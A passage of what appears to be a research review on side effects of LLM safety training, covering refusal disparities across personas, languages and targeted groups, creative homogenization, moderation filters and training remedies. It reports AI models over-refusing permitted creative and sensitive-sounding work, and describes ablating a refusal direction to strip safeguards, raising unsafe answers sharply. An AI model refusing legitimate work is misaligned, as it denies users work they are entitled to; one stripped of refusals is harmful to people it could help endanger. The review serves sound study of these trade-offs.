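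Personas still affected refusal rates in the models that refused often. Averaged over models and tasks, refusal rates were 14.7% for a Black persona, 12.3% for a White one, and about 8% for Muslim and transgender personas, compared with 4% to 5% for a man, a woman or an able-bodied person. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues describe the most affected groups as particularly vulnerable, but the high rate for White personas doesn't fit that description. A simpler explanation is that any mention of race makes some models more likely to refuse.

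It is also unclear whether these refusals harm the groups concerned. The prompts asked what a Black person would find offensive, and a model might reasonably decline to guess on behalf of millions of people. That is different from refusing to help a Black user with a story. An audit of how models treat users would have them state their background, or write in their own dialect, and then ask for something unrelated to it.

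The form of the question had a large effect on some models. When the prompt let the model explain its answer, Qwen1.5-32B refused 52% of the time and Gemma2-9B 40%. About a third of the prompts had this form, and they account for nearly all of these two models' refusals. When the prompt asked only for a label, refusals almost disappeared. Some of the counted refusals may have been ordinary answers to questions like "Would a Black person classify…?", because the program counted any response beginning with "No," as a refusal.

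### The cost of safety training in different languages

None of these audits compares a model with a version of itself that lacks safety training. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (Yoon, Park and Ritter, 2026) comes closer by comparing four released models with versions edited to be much less likely to refuse. The edit draws on earlier research, which found that refusal depends largely on one direction in a model's internal activity, a pattern that separates its responses to harmful prompts from those to harmless ones. Changing the model's parameters to remove this direction reduces refusals without further training.

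They used harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process, in English and in translations into Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai. Another AI model chose the more helpful of the two versions' answers. Yoon and colleagues define the safety cost in a language *L* as

$$\text{Cost}_L = P(\text{altered version preferred to original} \mid L).$$

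A score of 50% would mean that removing the refusal direction made no difference. Subtracting the English score from another language's score shows which language's speakers lose more. The comparison accounts for a model being weaker in Thai to begin with, because the versions with and without the refusal direction share that weakness.

The table gives average costs over three sets of prompts. The last column limits the comparison to pairs of answers of similar length, since judges may favour longer ones.

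| Model | English | Mean of the other five languages | Difference in points | Difference at similar length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 17.5% | 36.8% | +19.3 | +13.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 28.4% | 39.3% | +10.9 | +8.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 50.1% | 50.7% | +0.6 | −0.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 57.4% | 47.1% | −10.3 | −5.9 |

Users of other languages are worse off than English speakers with Gemma-3 and Qwen2.5, but Llama-3.3 shows hardly any difference and Qwen3 shows the reverse. Yoon and colleagues nonetheless write that users of other languages are "consistently" worse off.

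The word "cost" can also mislead. Gemma-3's costs are well below 50% on average, so the judge usually rated the original model more helpful than the altered one, even outside English. One reason is that the editing itself does some damage, lowering Gemma-3's average score on a set of general tasks from 66.0 to 62.2. Yoon and colleagues found that this damage was similar across languages, so the differences between languages are more reliable than the costs themselves.

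Refusals account for much of the difference on the prompts closest to the boundary between safe and unsafe. The original Gemma-3 refused 22% of these in English and between 33% and 53% in the other five languages, while the altered version refused none in any language. The model could evidently understand and answer the questions in Vietnamese, so weak Vietnamese can't explain the refusals. On the two easier sets, refusal rates differed much less between languages, but the original's answers still compared less well with the altered version's outside English than in English. When both versions answered, the judge's reasons mostly concerned practical detail and breadth. Someone asking in Arabic might therefore get fewer concrete steps without knowing that a fuller answer was possible.

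A control test links the problem to sensitive-sounding requests. On ordinary instructions, the difference between English and the other languages shrank to 6.2 points for Gemma-3 and disappeared for Qwen2.5. Native speakers of English, Korean and Chinese checked about a hundred comparisons each. When neither they nor the AI judge called a tie, they agreed with the judge on the better answer in 88% to 93% of cases.

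**Training with and without safety data.** Removing a refusal direction only approximates leaving out safety training, so Yoon and colleagues also trained two copies of the base model Qwen3-8B. Both learned from the same 60,000 multilingual instructions. One copy also received 20,000 more ordinary instructions, while the other received 20,000 English safety examples instead. This is close to the experiment missing from Janiak and colleagues' study, but it measured helpfulness, and testing Dhingra's claim would require measuring the diversity of the answers.

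The judge preferred the copy without safety data 57.9% of the time in English, but only 41.6% of the time on average in Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic and Thai. (Korean was left out because the small models wrote it too badly.) The safety data seem to have reduced helpfulness on sensitive-sounding requests in English, the language of the safety examples, but not in the other languages. This suggests that the data's language influences which users get less helpful answers. The extra examples differed in language and style as well as subject, so safety content may not explain the whole result. The experiment also used only one small model family, and English was already at a disadvantage in that family's released model.

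Yoon and colleagues attribute the small side effects of Qwen3's safety training outside English to safeguards that fail to engage there, but their own measurements give this explanation little support. On a separate set of harmful prompts, the released Qwen3-32B gave unsafe answers 6.7% of the time in English and 7.0% on average in the other five languages. The rate was highest in Korean (10.2%) and lowest in Chinese (3.5%). On these figures, at least, speakers of most of the other languages were about as well protected as English speakers and experienced smaller side effects.

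### Unequal protection from abuse

Protection can also depend on whom a harmful request targets. *Safety Is Not Universal* (Brito, Rios and colleagues, 2026) tested how reliably 14 models refused to produce hateful text about 16 minority groups. It used nearly 44,000 requests in English and Portuguese, divided almost equally among the groups in each language. Within a single model, the defence rate (the share of requests safely refused) varied by up to 42% between groups.

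Averaged over the models, the defence rate in English was 12.3 points above average for Black people and 6.5 above for LGBTQIA+ people, but 3.4 below for women and 8.1 below for disabled people. Models protected Mexicans well and Chinese people poorly, even though both are frequent targets of xenophobic abuse. The pattern in Portuguese was broadly the same, but the differences were about half as large. Brito and colleagues suggest that the groups models learn to protect reflect the issues most prominent in American public debate, rather than a general rule against abusing people for who they are.

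The audit's requests started from different hateful statements for each group, so some of the variation may reflect how easy the statements are to recognise as hateful. If the statements about disabled people tend to be subtler, a model could protect that group less well without having any group-specific rule. Swapping only the group's name within the same statement would rule this out, provided the statement still made sense.

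Among the Qwen3 models, the overall defence rate rose from 2% with 1.7 billion parameters to 16% with 32 billion. The standard deviation between groups rose from 0.004 to 0.062. Some increase was almost inevitable, because groups can't differ much when all their rates are near zero, but the standard deviation also grew relative to the average, from about a fifth of it to nearly two fifths. The 32-billion model refused 31% of requests for abuse of Black people but only 7% to 8% of those about people with mental or physical disabilities.

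With an average of 2% and such a small spread, the groups at the bottom must have started near 2%, so they still gained a few points as the gap widened, while others gained almost thirty. Model size also isn't decisive, since Llama-3.2-1B had an overall defence rate of 36%, more than twice that of the largest Qwen3 model, and a slightly smaller spread between groups. Developers can apparently achieve more protection without more inequality, even in a very small model.

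**Targeted training.** Brito and colleagues then trained this small Llama model with DPO, pairing its harmful answers with another model's refusals. They left every request about Native Americans out of the training data and tested the model on those requests. Its defence rate for the group rose from 0.32 to 0.73. Safety training can extend to a group that the training examples never mention, which may help groups too small to have much data of their own.

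The result doesn't establish that the gap between groups narrowed. Every group might have gained by the same amount, and Brito and colleagues didn't compare the spread before and after training. They also included no harmless requests, so the model may have learned to refuse anything that mentions a minority. The rise from 0.32 to 0.73 would be much less welcome if the model also began to refuse stories about Native American families.

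Some of the groups that models protect best are also ones whose mention leads to false refusals. Black, LGBTQIA+ and Muslim people had above-average protection in Brito and colleagues' audit, and Black, transgender and Muslim personas had some of the highest refusal rates in Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues'. Women ranked low on both protection and refusals. The two studies mostly tested different models, so the match is only suggestive, but it would make sense if safety training teaches models to associate certain groups with danger, whatever the user wants to write about them. In that case, raising protection for disabled people by the same method might also lead to more false refusals involving them, unless the training included harmless requests about them.

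### What safety training causes and what it fails to cure

Yoon and colleagues' comparisons help separate the harms by cause. Safety training is most clearly the cause of false refusals. In Gemma-3, they largely disappear when the refusal direction is removed, and in the training experiment, adding safety data made answers to sensitive-sounding English requests less helpful. Still, false refusals look more like a side effect than a trade-off, because released models differ so much.

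Too little protection is mostly a problem that safety training fails to fix fully. With their refusal direction removed, the four models gave unsafe answers to between 30% and 85% of harmful prompts, depending on the model and language, compared with 3% to 16% for the original models. The improvement varied by language. For Llama-3.3, unsafe answers fell from 30.5% to 7.9% in English but only from 34.9% to 16.2% in Vietnamese. Vietnamese speakers were still considerably safer than they would have been without safety training, but the unsafe-answer rate in Vietnamese was now twice the English rate, and the gap had grown from about 4 percentage points to 8.

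These audits suggest why some groups might be missing from a model's output, but none of them counted who appears when a model writes freely. Word filters and quality filters can remove a group's text before safety training begins, and reward models can penalise a dialect for reasons unrelated to harm. Yoon and colleagues' altered models are publicly available, so researchers could do a first check with little effort by asking the original and altered versions for a few hundred stories each and counting the families' backgrounds. A difference would suggest that the refusal mechanism affects who appears. If there were no difference, safety training could still have changed the stories in a way that removing the refusal direction doesn't undo, so researchers would still need to compare models trained with and without safety data.

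Outsiders can't run this check on closed commercial models, because editing a model requires access to its parameters. The developers of these models could run it, or could compare checkpoints from before and after safety training, which would avoid the side effects of editing.

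## Studies of people who write with safety-trained models

Audits test a model on its own, but writers can edit or ignore its suggestions, so their finished work could stay as varied as before even if the model's output has little variety. Some researchers have tested this by comparing texts that people wrote with and without a model's help. Others have studied what happens when a safety restriction interferes with a writer's work.

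### Essays written alone, with a base model and with a post-trained model

For *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, Padmakumar and He (2023) hired 38 experienced writers from the United States. The writers wrote short essays on ten questions, such as whether listening to a book is as good as reading it. They wrote 100 essays alone, 100 with the base model GPT-3, and 100 with InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained on human feedback. Each writer worked in all three conditions, on different topics.

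When a writer pressed a key, the model offered five ways to continue the text, each up to 30 tokens long. Writers had to ask for suggestions at least five times per essay but could reject them all. They accepted a suggestion about 70% of the time with either model, and the models wrote about a third of the text.

To measure similarity, Padmakumar and He compared each essay with every other essay on the same topic. Their main measure, Rouge-L, is based on the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order. It can miss shared ideas that are expressed in different words, so they also had another AI model summarise each essay as a list of about seven key points, and compared the lists. They then grouped near-identical points and counted the distinct ones that remained.

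| Measure | Alone | With GPT-3 | With InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average similarity of key points (Rouge-L) | 0.154 | 0.158 | 0.166 |
| Distinct key points, as a share of all key points | 94% | 93% | 88% |
| Distinct five-word phrases, as a share of all such phrases | 99.1% | 98.8% | 97.7% |

Essays written with InstructGPT were significantly more alike than the other two sets, while those written with GPT-3 did not differ significantly from essays written alone. The effect is modest. Each set of 100 essays contained nearly 700 key points, so the InstructGPT set had about 44 fewer distinct points than the set written alone. (The second row depends on how similar two points must be to count as the same, but InstructGPT came last at all four settings that Padmakumar and He tried.)

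The software recorded every keystroke, so the researchers could separate the writers' own words from the model's. At least within a single session, the writers' own phrases and arguments were about as varied with InstructGPT as with GPT-3. The loss of diversity came from the text they accepted from InstructGPT, whose five suggestions at any one point were also more alike than GPT-3's (0.20 on Rouge-L, against 0.11). This suggests that a more varied model would remove most of the effect.

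Padmakumar and He did not isolate the effect of safety training, since InstructGPT differs from GPT-3 in all of its post-training. Refusals probably don't explain the results, because questions about topics like audiobooks or pay for college athletes rarely prompt them. Safety training could still have affected how the model writes about harmless topics.

### Sameness that no single writer can see

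Anderson, Shah and Kreminski (2024), in *Homogenization Effects of Large Language Models on Human Creative Ideation*, analysed brainstorming by 33 people. Participants had eight minutes per question to think of ideas that nobody else would have, such as ways to make a stuffed toy more fun or things that would happen if gravity became very weak. Each person used ChatGPT for half of the questions and, for the other half, Oblique Strategies, a deck of cards with advice for artists such as "Turn it upside down".

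With ChatGPT, people produced more ideas than with the cards, in more categories and with more detail, but felt less responsible for them. Each person's ideas were just as varied, but different people's ideas were more alike.

Suppose ChatGPT gives three novelists the same list of six quite different plots. Each novelist has enough variety to choose from, but the group has six plots instead of the eighteen that three distinct lists would provide. A writer who sees only her own list can't notice the overlap, so asking writers would not reveal it.

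Anderson and colleagues did not vary safety training either, and they had no base model for comparison. The cards never mention toys or gravity, so people had to supply all the content. Any tool that suggests finished ideas to everyone might make a group's ideas more alike, however its developers trained it.

Moon, Green and Kushlev, in *Homogenizing effect of large language models (LLMs) on creative diversity*, analysed 2,200 college admissions essays to measure how many new ideas each additional essay adds to a collection. Essays by people added more than essays by GPT-4. An invented example shows why this difference matters more in large collections. If each essay uses one idea drawn at random from a stock of 100, ten essays will contain about 9.6 different ideas on average, compared with about 6.5 if the stock is ten. After 50 essays, the averages are about 39 and just under 10, and the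 next essay has a 61% chance of adding a new idea with the larger stock and a 0.5% chance with the smaller one.

This study compares essays written by a model with essays written by people, so it doesn't measure the effects of co-writing or safety training. Even a base model, without safety training, might have fewer ideas than a few thousand teenagers.

Two larger studies looked at what applicants actually submitted. *Impersonal Statements* compared the essays of 83,160 college applicants from before and after the release of ChatGPT. The later essays used more varied words, but their ideas and themes were more alike, a combination also found in stories by Olmo 3's reasoning model. The convergence was stronger among applicants from outside the cultural mainstream, one of the few signs in this literature that sameness may harm some groups more than others. Their essays may have been more distinctive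 to begin with, or they may have used ChatGPT more. In *The Creative Link Between Words and Ideas is Weakening*, Moon, Kushlev and colleagues tested the same hypothesis on 372,793 applicants. Before-and-after comparisons like these can't separate the effect of ChatGPT, let alone of one part of its training, from anything else that changed in the meantime.

*Does generative AI make us think alike?* (de Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) gives the best estimate of the overall effect, combining 61 results from 19 studies. It found a small but statistically significant loss of variety between users, which publication bias did not explain. The loss was larger when the task tightly limited what people could write about. The estimate measures the effect of using AI, so it doesn't show how much of the loss, if any, comes from safety training.

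Anderson and colleagues cite a study by Begus (2023) in which GPT's short stories varied less in structure than people's but had characters who were more diverse in gender and sexuality. If developers' efforts to avoid bias contributed to this diversity, then one part of post-training improved representation even though the plots were too alike.

### Comedians and refusals

None of these studies examined what happens when a model refuses to help a writer. For *A Robot Walks into a Bar*, Mirowski, Mathewson and colleagues (2024) held three-hour workshops with 20 professional comedians who already used AI in their work. Ten took part in person at the Edinburgh Festival Fringe in August 2023, and ten took part online. The comedians spent about 45 minutes writing with ChatGPT or Google's Bard, filled in questionnaires and then joined an hour-long group discussion.

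The comedians gave the models an average of 54.6 out of 100 as creative tools, on a scale where 50 counts as mediocre. Many called the material bland, though some found it useful for a first draft or the structure of a sketch. Their complaints about safety restrictions were more specific:

- One woman asked for a comic monologue about Asian women and got a statement about respect and inclusion instead. Another participant pointed out that the model readily wrote a monologue from the perspective of a white man.
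- A comedian who writes dark material said the model seemed to take it as a sign of suicide risk and stopped helping.
- Another could not use the terms "white supremacy" or "terrorist" and had to find other words. They expected people of colour to meet this obstacle more often, because such topics matter more to them.

Several comedians also objected that the restriction comes too early. A comedian normally writes the offensive version first and then decides what to cut, but a filter blocks that version before the comedian can see it.

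Safety restrictions explain only some of the complaints about representation. When one comedian switched the whole conversation to Indian languages, the characters were still called Maria, Evan and Lexi. A model trained mostly on Western stories would produce such names even without safety training, and participants partly blamed the training text.

The workshops with 20 comedians are good evidence that such refusals happened and hindered people who know their craft, but they give little indication of how common the refusals are. If five out of 20 randomly chosen comedians had met such a refusal, the true share among all comedians could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 49%. These 20 were not a random sample, and people in a group discussion influence each other. Mirowski and colleagues had predicted complaints about bias, censorship, missing context and blandness, and then asked about those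 subjects, which they acknowledge can steer the answers. They collected no demographic data, so one can't compare the experience of minority comedians with that of others.

Self-reports are also better evidence of what users experienced than of what caused it. A user can't tell whether a refusal comes from safety training, a hidden instruction that the company adds to each conversation, or chance. The contrast between the Asian women and the white man amounts to an audit with one pair of prompts, far too few to rule out chance. The models also date from 2023, and false refusals have since nearly disappeared from some model families.

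### Television scripts and a moderation filter

*Auditing GPT's Content Moderation Guardrails* (Mahomed, Crawford and colleagues, 2024) measured a safety restriction on a much larger scale. The researchers had noticed that ChatGPT often refused to write television scripts, citing OpenAI guidelines that at the time banned things such as explicit content and references to self-harm. They then tested OpenAI's moderation endpoint, a separate program that scores a text in 11 categories, such as violence and harassment, and flags it if any score passes a threshold.

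The researchers had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write scripts from summaries of 1,392 episodes of 100 popular American shows, then ran these and 81 real scripts through the moderation program. It flagged 69.1% of the real scripts, 18.6% of GPT-3.5's and 17.2% of GPT-4's. It flagged half of the real scripts even for shows rated TV-PG, a rating that covers much family viewing.

Violence was the main reason. Superhero shows such as *Luke Cage* and *Daredevil* had the highest rates for generated scripts, at more than 45%. Animated shows also had high rates, mostly for harassment, because they included *South Park* and *The Simpsons*.

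The gap between real and generated scripts is less informative than it looks, because real scripts averaged 11,728 words, while generated ones averaged only about 576 in a pilot test. If each 576-word stretch of a real script had an independent 6% chance of being flagged, about 71% of full-length scripts would be flagged at least once, even though page for page they would be only a third as likely to be flagged as the generated scripts.

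A flag also doesn't always block a text. In late 2023, ChatGPT showed some flagged texts with an orange warning, which a writer could ignore, and hid others behind a red one. The moderation program's output doesn't distinguish between the two, so Mahomed and colleagues' conclusion that ChatGPT would block much of popular television is too strong. A study described by the University of Chicago recommends that platforms use warnings instead of blocks where possible.

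The moderation program doesn't change the language model's parameters, so it isn't safety training in the sense used here. It can block violent scripts without making the model's stories more alike. Mahomed and colleagues did find hints that safety training had changed the scripts. The program flagged the most detailed summaries more often than the scripts GPT-4 wrote from them, and generated scripts scored much lower than real ones for sexual content. GPT-4 may have toned the stories down, and some of its responses were refusals rather than scripts. But shortening an episode to a few hundred words also removes many scenes, and the study had no version of GPT-4 without safety training for comparison.

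They also looked for unequal treatment of social groups, using viewers' tags such as "gay" or "Muslim", but too few episodes had each tag for a firm result. *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation* (2024) audits five moderation systems for such unequal treatment. It notes that earlier test sets consist mostly of short texts such as tweets, which are a poor guide to how a filter handles a script.

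### Depiction and endorsement

The comedians had trouble with "white supremacy" and *Daredevil* was flagged because a filter that reacts to a word or a topic, like the blocklist used on the C4 web text, can't distinguish depiction from endorsement. A joke against racists shares much of its vocabulary with a racist joke, and a script can include a beating in order to condemn it.

Filtering by subject affects both creative use and representation, even if the filter doesn't depend on anyone's identity. Suppose 30% of one group's jokes are about racism, compared with 5% of everyone else's, and a filter blocks 60% of jokes on that subject. The group loses 18% of its material and everyone else loses 3%, so a smaller share of the group's jokes reaches the page and the tool is less useful to its members. The refused monologue about Asian women would be a more direct failure if naming the group was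 enough to trigger the restriction.

Some of this is avoidable, because the rest of the text often shows whether a scene depicts violence or recommends it. OpenAI's moderation program already makes a similar distinction for self-harm, with separate scores for mentioning it, intending it and giving instructions. It flags instructions at a much lower score, about 0.01 compared with 0.38 for self-harm in general. But it flags a text that crosses the threshold in any one category, so a sufficiently frank scene about a suicidal character can still be flagged. For violence, the program only separates graphic content from the rest. Therapy raises the same difficulty, since clients have to be able to talk about self-harm, so Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Content Moderation in Therapy Conversations*, tested moderation systems from OpenAI, Meta and Google on real therapy sessions.

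In other cases, such as reclaimed slurs, the text alone doesn't show whether the language is acceptable. A comedy club provides some of the context, including an adult audience that has chosen to be there. Mirowski and colleagues suggest giving models this kind of context and letting artists decide how to moderate the output. But they acknowledge that some users may not want a reclaimed slur from a model even when the filter allows it, because a comedian can use the word as a member of the group and answer to the audience for it, while a model belongs to no group.

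## Methods that aim to keep both safety and variety

If a new method restores a model's variety without making it less safe, the earlier loss of variety was a side effect rather than a trade-off with safety. New training methods are therefore possible remedies and also evidence about what caused the loss. Researchers can get this evidence only by measuring both safety and variety on the same models, but most studies of these methods measured only one.

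### Training on rare but good answers

DPO usually trains a model to prefer the best-scoring answer to a prompt over the worst-scoring one. Diverse Preference Optimization (DivPO), by Lanchantin and colleagues, keeps DPO's training procedure but picks the pairs differently. The model writes a pool of answers to each prompt, and a reward model scores them. Answers that score close enough to the best count as good, and those close enough to the worst count as bad. DivPO then trains the model to prefer the rarest good answer over the most common bad one. If the good answers are three stories about a family moving away and one about pigeons, DivPO picks the pigeon story, even if it scored slightly lower.

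Rarity can mean a low probability under the model, unusual words, or a judgment by another AI model. The table shows results for the random characters that Llama often named Astrid. Variety is the number of different first names, cities or occupations divided by the number of valid outputs, averaged over the three categories. The "online" versions train on new answers that the model generates as it changes. In both DivPO rows, rarity is based on word frequency.

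| Model | Valid outputs | Variety | Quality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B before this training | 45.5% | 24.1% | 0.141 |
| DPO | 99.3% | 20.4% | 0.142 |
| DivPO | 98.7% | 45.0% | 0.139 |
| Online DPO | 99.99% | 8.5% | 0.139 |
| Online DivPO | 99.8% | 54.1% | 0.141 |

Online DivPO produced more than six times as much variety as online DPO at about the same quality. The "45.6% more diverse" in the paper's abstract is the difference in percentage points. The measure somewhat understates the variety of models with many valid outputs, because names repeat more often in a longer list. Llama gave about 1,390 different first names in 4,550 valid outputs before training and about 2,280 in 9,925 after ordinary DPO, so ordinary DPO's apparent loss of variety may not be real. Online DPO clearly did reduce variety, giving only about 1,160 different names in nearly 10,000 outputs, compared with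 5,190 for online DivPO.

More names don't necessarily mean better representation, because DivPO rewards rarity and has no target for how often each group should appear.

Lanchantin and colleagues also asked models for five words that could feature in a story with a given title. For "The Eyes of the World", 16 lists from the DPO model contained 31 different words, and "witness" came up 11 times. DivPO's lists contained 58 different words and had the same average quality score. The gain was less clear when an unmodified Llama turned such lists into one-paragraph stories. Stories from Llama's own lists had 766 different words and a quality score of 0.161. Stories from DivPO's lists ranged from 709 words at 0.164 to 921 words at 0.153, depending on the settings, and no setting beat Llama's own lists on both measures.

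Lanchantin and colleagues didn't measure safety, and DivPO could make some safety errors worse. Suppose a model writes 100 answers to a request for a drug recipe. Ninety-five are similar refusals, and five contain the recipe. If the reward model mistakenly scores one of those five as good, DivPO would choose it as the example to imitate, because it is the rarest of the answers scored as good. Developers could avoid this by using DivPO only on harmless prompts and ordinary preference pairs on harmful ones.

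### Keeping a base model's range of subjects

Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model how to answer, but also which subjects the example answers tend to choose. Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, separate the two. While training the base model, they put short tags, such as topic, location and characters, before each passage, so that the model learns to write tags and then text that fits them. During fine-tuning, the model sees a prompt, the tags for the example answer and the answer itself, but it learns only from errors in the answer. Its choice of tags should therefore stay close to the base model's. In use, the model writes tags before each answer, and the user sees only the answer.

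Write *z* for the tags, *R* for the base model's way of choosing them, and *Q* for the way of answering learned in fine-tuning. The method aims at

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_z R(z \mid x)\, Q(y \mid x, z).$$

Ordinary fine-tuning replaces *R* as well, with whatever narrower choice of subjects the examples contain.

To measure variety, Springer and colleagues had an AI model label each story on eight attributes, including location, genre and cultural context, and averaged the entropy of the labels:

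| Model | 0.6 billion parameters | 1 billion | 2.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 8.24 | 8.47 | 8.56 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 6.86 | 6.64 | 6.88 |
| Fine-tuning with tags | 7.87 | 7.67 | 8.30 |
| Share of the loss avoided | 73% | 56% | 85% |

The largest model kept nearly all of the base model's variety and scored about as well as the ordinary version on general knowledge and reasoning (62.3% versus 62.4%) and school mathematics (36.4% versus 35.4%). Most of the lost variety was therefore a side effect of how ordinary fine-tuning works. In a further experiment that supports the proposed cause, Springer and colleagues fine-tuned models on stories covering fewer topics. The output of ordinary models became less varied along with the data, while the output of models with tags lost much less variety.

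Such a remedy may matter more for large models. In the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, with up to 72 billion parameters, stories became more varied with size among base models but less varied among chat models. Springer and colleagues suggest that larger models fit the narrow fine-tuning data more closely. They tested their remedy only on small models, though, and developers can't just add it to an existing model, because variety stayed close to the level of ordinary fine-tuning when the base model had not learned from tagged text.

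They didn't test refusals either, and the method could weaken them, because a decision to refuse is partly a choice of subject. If a fine-tuning example is a refusal, its tags probably describe a refusal, and the model learns to refuse when it sees such tags. But when the model chooses its own tags for a request for a drug recipe, it follows the base model, which may be more likely to write "TOPIC: chemistry". The method could then preserve the base model's tendency to supply the recipe along with its range of plots. Developers could train the model's choice of tags on harmful requests only, which should restore the refusals without changing the tags for stories.

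### Asking for several answers with probabilities

Verbalized sampling, Zhang and colleagues' remedy for typicality bias, needs no training. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of asking a model for five jokes about coffee and the probability of each. The model might give the first joke 0.35 and the second 0.25, and a program then picks one at random, weighted by these probabilities. Ten users who each want one joke would get a mix instead of all getting the same one.

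It isn't clear how much the stated probabilities add. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) tested the method on simple questions with many answers and measured coverage, roughly the share of valid answers that the model found. With up to 100 answers per question, GPT-4o covered 77.6% and an 8-billion-parameter Llama covered 89.3% when given the original verbalized-sampling prompt. They did better with an ordinary request for many answers, covering 92.8% and 92.4%. Much of the benefit may therefore come from asking for a list. But covering the answers to a factual question is easier to define as a task than writing different stories, so this result may not carry over to fiction.

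Zhang and colleagues report that verbalized sampling doesn't make models less safe. The method changes the prompt and not the model's parameters, so any safety training remains in place. But asking for a list gives the model more chances to produce an unsafe answer. If each answer independently has a 1% chance of being unsafe, a list of five has a 4.9% chance of including at least one unsafe answer. A safety check should therefore cover the whole list, particularly if the user can see it.

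### Judging the answer instead of the request

Developers can also change what safety training rewards. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the method OpenAI used for GPT-5. In the paper's example, a user asks for the electrical settings needed to set off a firework compound from a distance. OpenAI's earlier model o3 gave full details when the request read like a physics exercise, but refused when the request began "Tell me how to light a pyrogen at a distance". The information requested was the same, so judging the user's apparent intent made o3 both too lenient and too strict.

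Safe-completion training gives the model three options. It can answer in full, give general guidance without the dangerous details, or decline and suggest something safer. In reinforcement learning, each answer gets a helpfulness score *h* and a safety score *s*, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product:

$$r = h \times s.$$

For the story with the drug-dealing cousin, a version with a usable recipe might score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, for a reward of 1 × 0 = 0. A bare apology might earn 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, and a vivid scene that leaves out the quantities might earn 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. A good alternative also counts as helpful, so training encourages the model to offer one when it can't do what the user asked.

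Yuan and colleagues tested this on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, comparing two models whose training was otherwise the same, including the amount of safety training. The new method made answers safer on requests with both legitimate and harmful uses, kept safety about the same on clearly malicious ones, and substantially raised helpfulness. Refusal training had therefore reduced helpfulness more than safety required. The helpfulness averages include only answers judged safe, though, so they cover somewhat different sets of answers for the two models.

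Yuan and colleagues did not measure variety, although they could have, because they sampled four answers to each prompt. If every safe answer gets a safety score of 1, its reward equals its helpfulness score, so in theory the safety score, like the ideal filter, should not affect the variety of safe stories.

When safety scores can be partial, the formula doesn't strictly enforce the limit. An answer with a minor violation might score 0.8 for safety and 1 for helpfulness, which gives it a higher reward than a fully safe answer that scores 0.7 for helpfulness.

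Safe completions can also become uniform. In the fireworks example, GPT-5 declined, pointed to professional standards and offered to draft a checklist. If a model used this format for every sensitive request, its answers would be more useful than apologies alone but might hardly vary. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a related approach that leaves the decision to refuse unchanged and adds explanations and constructive alternatives.

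### Measuring which aims conflict

How often two qualities favour different answers may affect whether a developer can improve both together. In *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, Tsoi and Dönmez (2026) tested two ways to predict this before preference training. The first is the conflict rate, the share of answer pairs in which the more helpful answer is worse on the other quality. The second is the correlation between helpfulness and the other quality across a supervised model's answers.

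They then trained 7-billion-parameter models with a version of DPO that combines two objectives. A weight *w* sets the importance of helpfulness, and each weight produces a separate model. People had scored the answers in HelpSteer, one of the two datasets, while GPT-4 had scored those in UltraFeedback. These are all seven pairs of objectives, with verbosity trained in both directions:

| Helpfulness paired with | Dataset | Correlation | Conflict rate | Weights at which both improve | Weights at which both averages rise with repetition control |
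|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | HelpSteer | 0.981 | 2.7% | All | All |
| Coherence | HelpSteer | 0.911 | 6.7% | All | All |
| Complexity | HelpSteer | 0.095 | 20.2% | 2 of 5 | All |
| Verbosity (longer answers) | HelpSteer | −0.162 | 22.6% | Only 0.9 | All |
| Verbosity (shorter answers) | HelpSteer | 0.162 | 77.4% | None | None |
| Honesty | UltraFeedback | 0.854 | 18.1% | None | All |
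| Instruction-following | UltraFeedback | 0.879 | 16.4% | None | All |
| Truthfulness | UltraFeedback | 0.810 | 19.2% | None | None |

The predictions were fairly accurate for HelpSteer. Correctness and coherence rarely conflicted with helpfulness and improved along with it, while shorter answers were usually less helpful. On UltraFeedback, the objectives were highly correlated but did not improve together as predicted.

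Much of the apparent conflict in UltraFeedback came from how the models generated text. Some wrote answers averaging more than 900 words, nearly all with repeated phrases. Tsoi and Dönmez generated the answers again with a penalty on repetition. The last column compares the trained models' average scores with the supervised model's under the same penalty. Honesty and instruction-following then improved along with helpfulness at every weight tested, but truthfulness still fell and shorter answers still conflicted with helpfulness. The same reward model scored both sets, so it may simply give repetitive text lower scores, and some of the gains are too small to be reliable.

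None of the pairs includes variety between answers. Tsoi and Dönmez generated one answer per prompt and measured only repetition within it. But their first prediction would be easy to adapt. Researchers could take pairs of harmless stories and count how often the one with the higher safety score is also the more common type of story. If this happened about half the time, the safety scores would give little reason to expect a loss of variety. If it happened much more often, researchers would have identified a conflict before training a model.

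**Helpfulness and harmlessness.** Tsoi and Dönmez used a separate dataset for this pair and measured it only after training:

| Weight on helpfulness | Helpfulness (higher is better) | Harm (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.24 | −2.37 |
| 0.2 | 0.99 | 2.10 |
| 0.4 | 2.42 | 5.82 |
| 0.6 | 4.47 | 9.86 |
| 0.8 | 5.80 | 11.76 |
| 1 | 8.48 | 13.20 |

Each increase in the weight made the model more helpful and more harmful, so all six models are on the frontier. But among the models trained at weights in between, the one at 0.7 scored 3.54 for helpfulness and 10.58 for harm, which is worse on both than the model at 0.6. The models at 0.1 and 0.9 were also worse on both than the models at 0.2 and 0.8, respectively. Averaging the parameters of the models at 0.2 and 0.4 produced a model that was more helpful and less harmful than the one trained directly at 0.3. Tsoi and Dönmez trained each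 model only once, so chance may explain these differences, but a curve through a few models doesn't show the best that training can achieve.

### Training steps that improve both aims

A weighted sum of two objectives can miss a change to the model that would improve both. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, look for such changes at every step of training. Their method, RACO, uses gradients, which show how a small change to each parameter would affect an objective. It works as follows:

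1. Compute the direction of fastest improvement for each objective on a batch of preference pairs.
2. Add the directions together, weighted by the developer's priorities.
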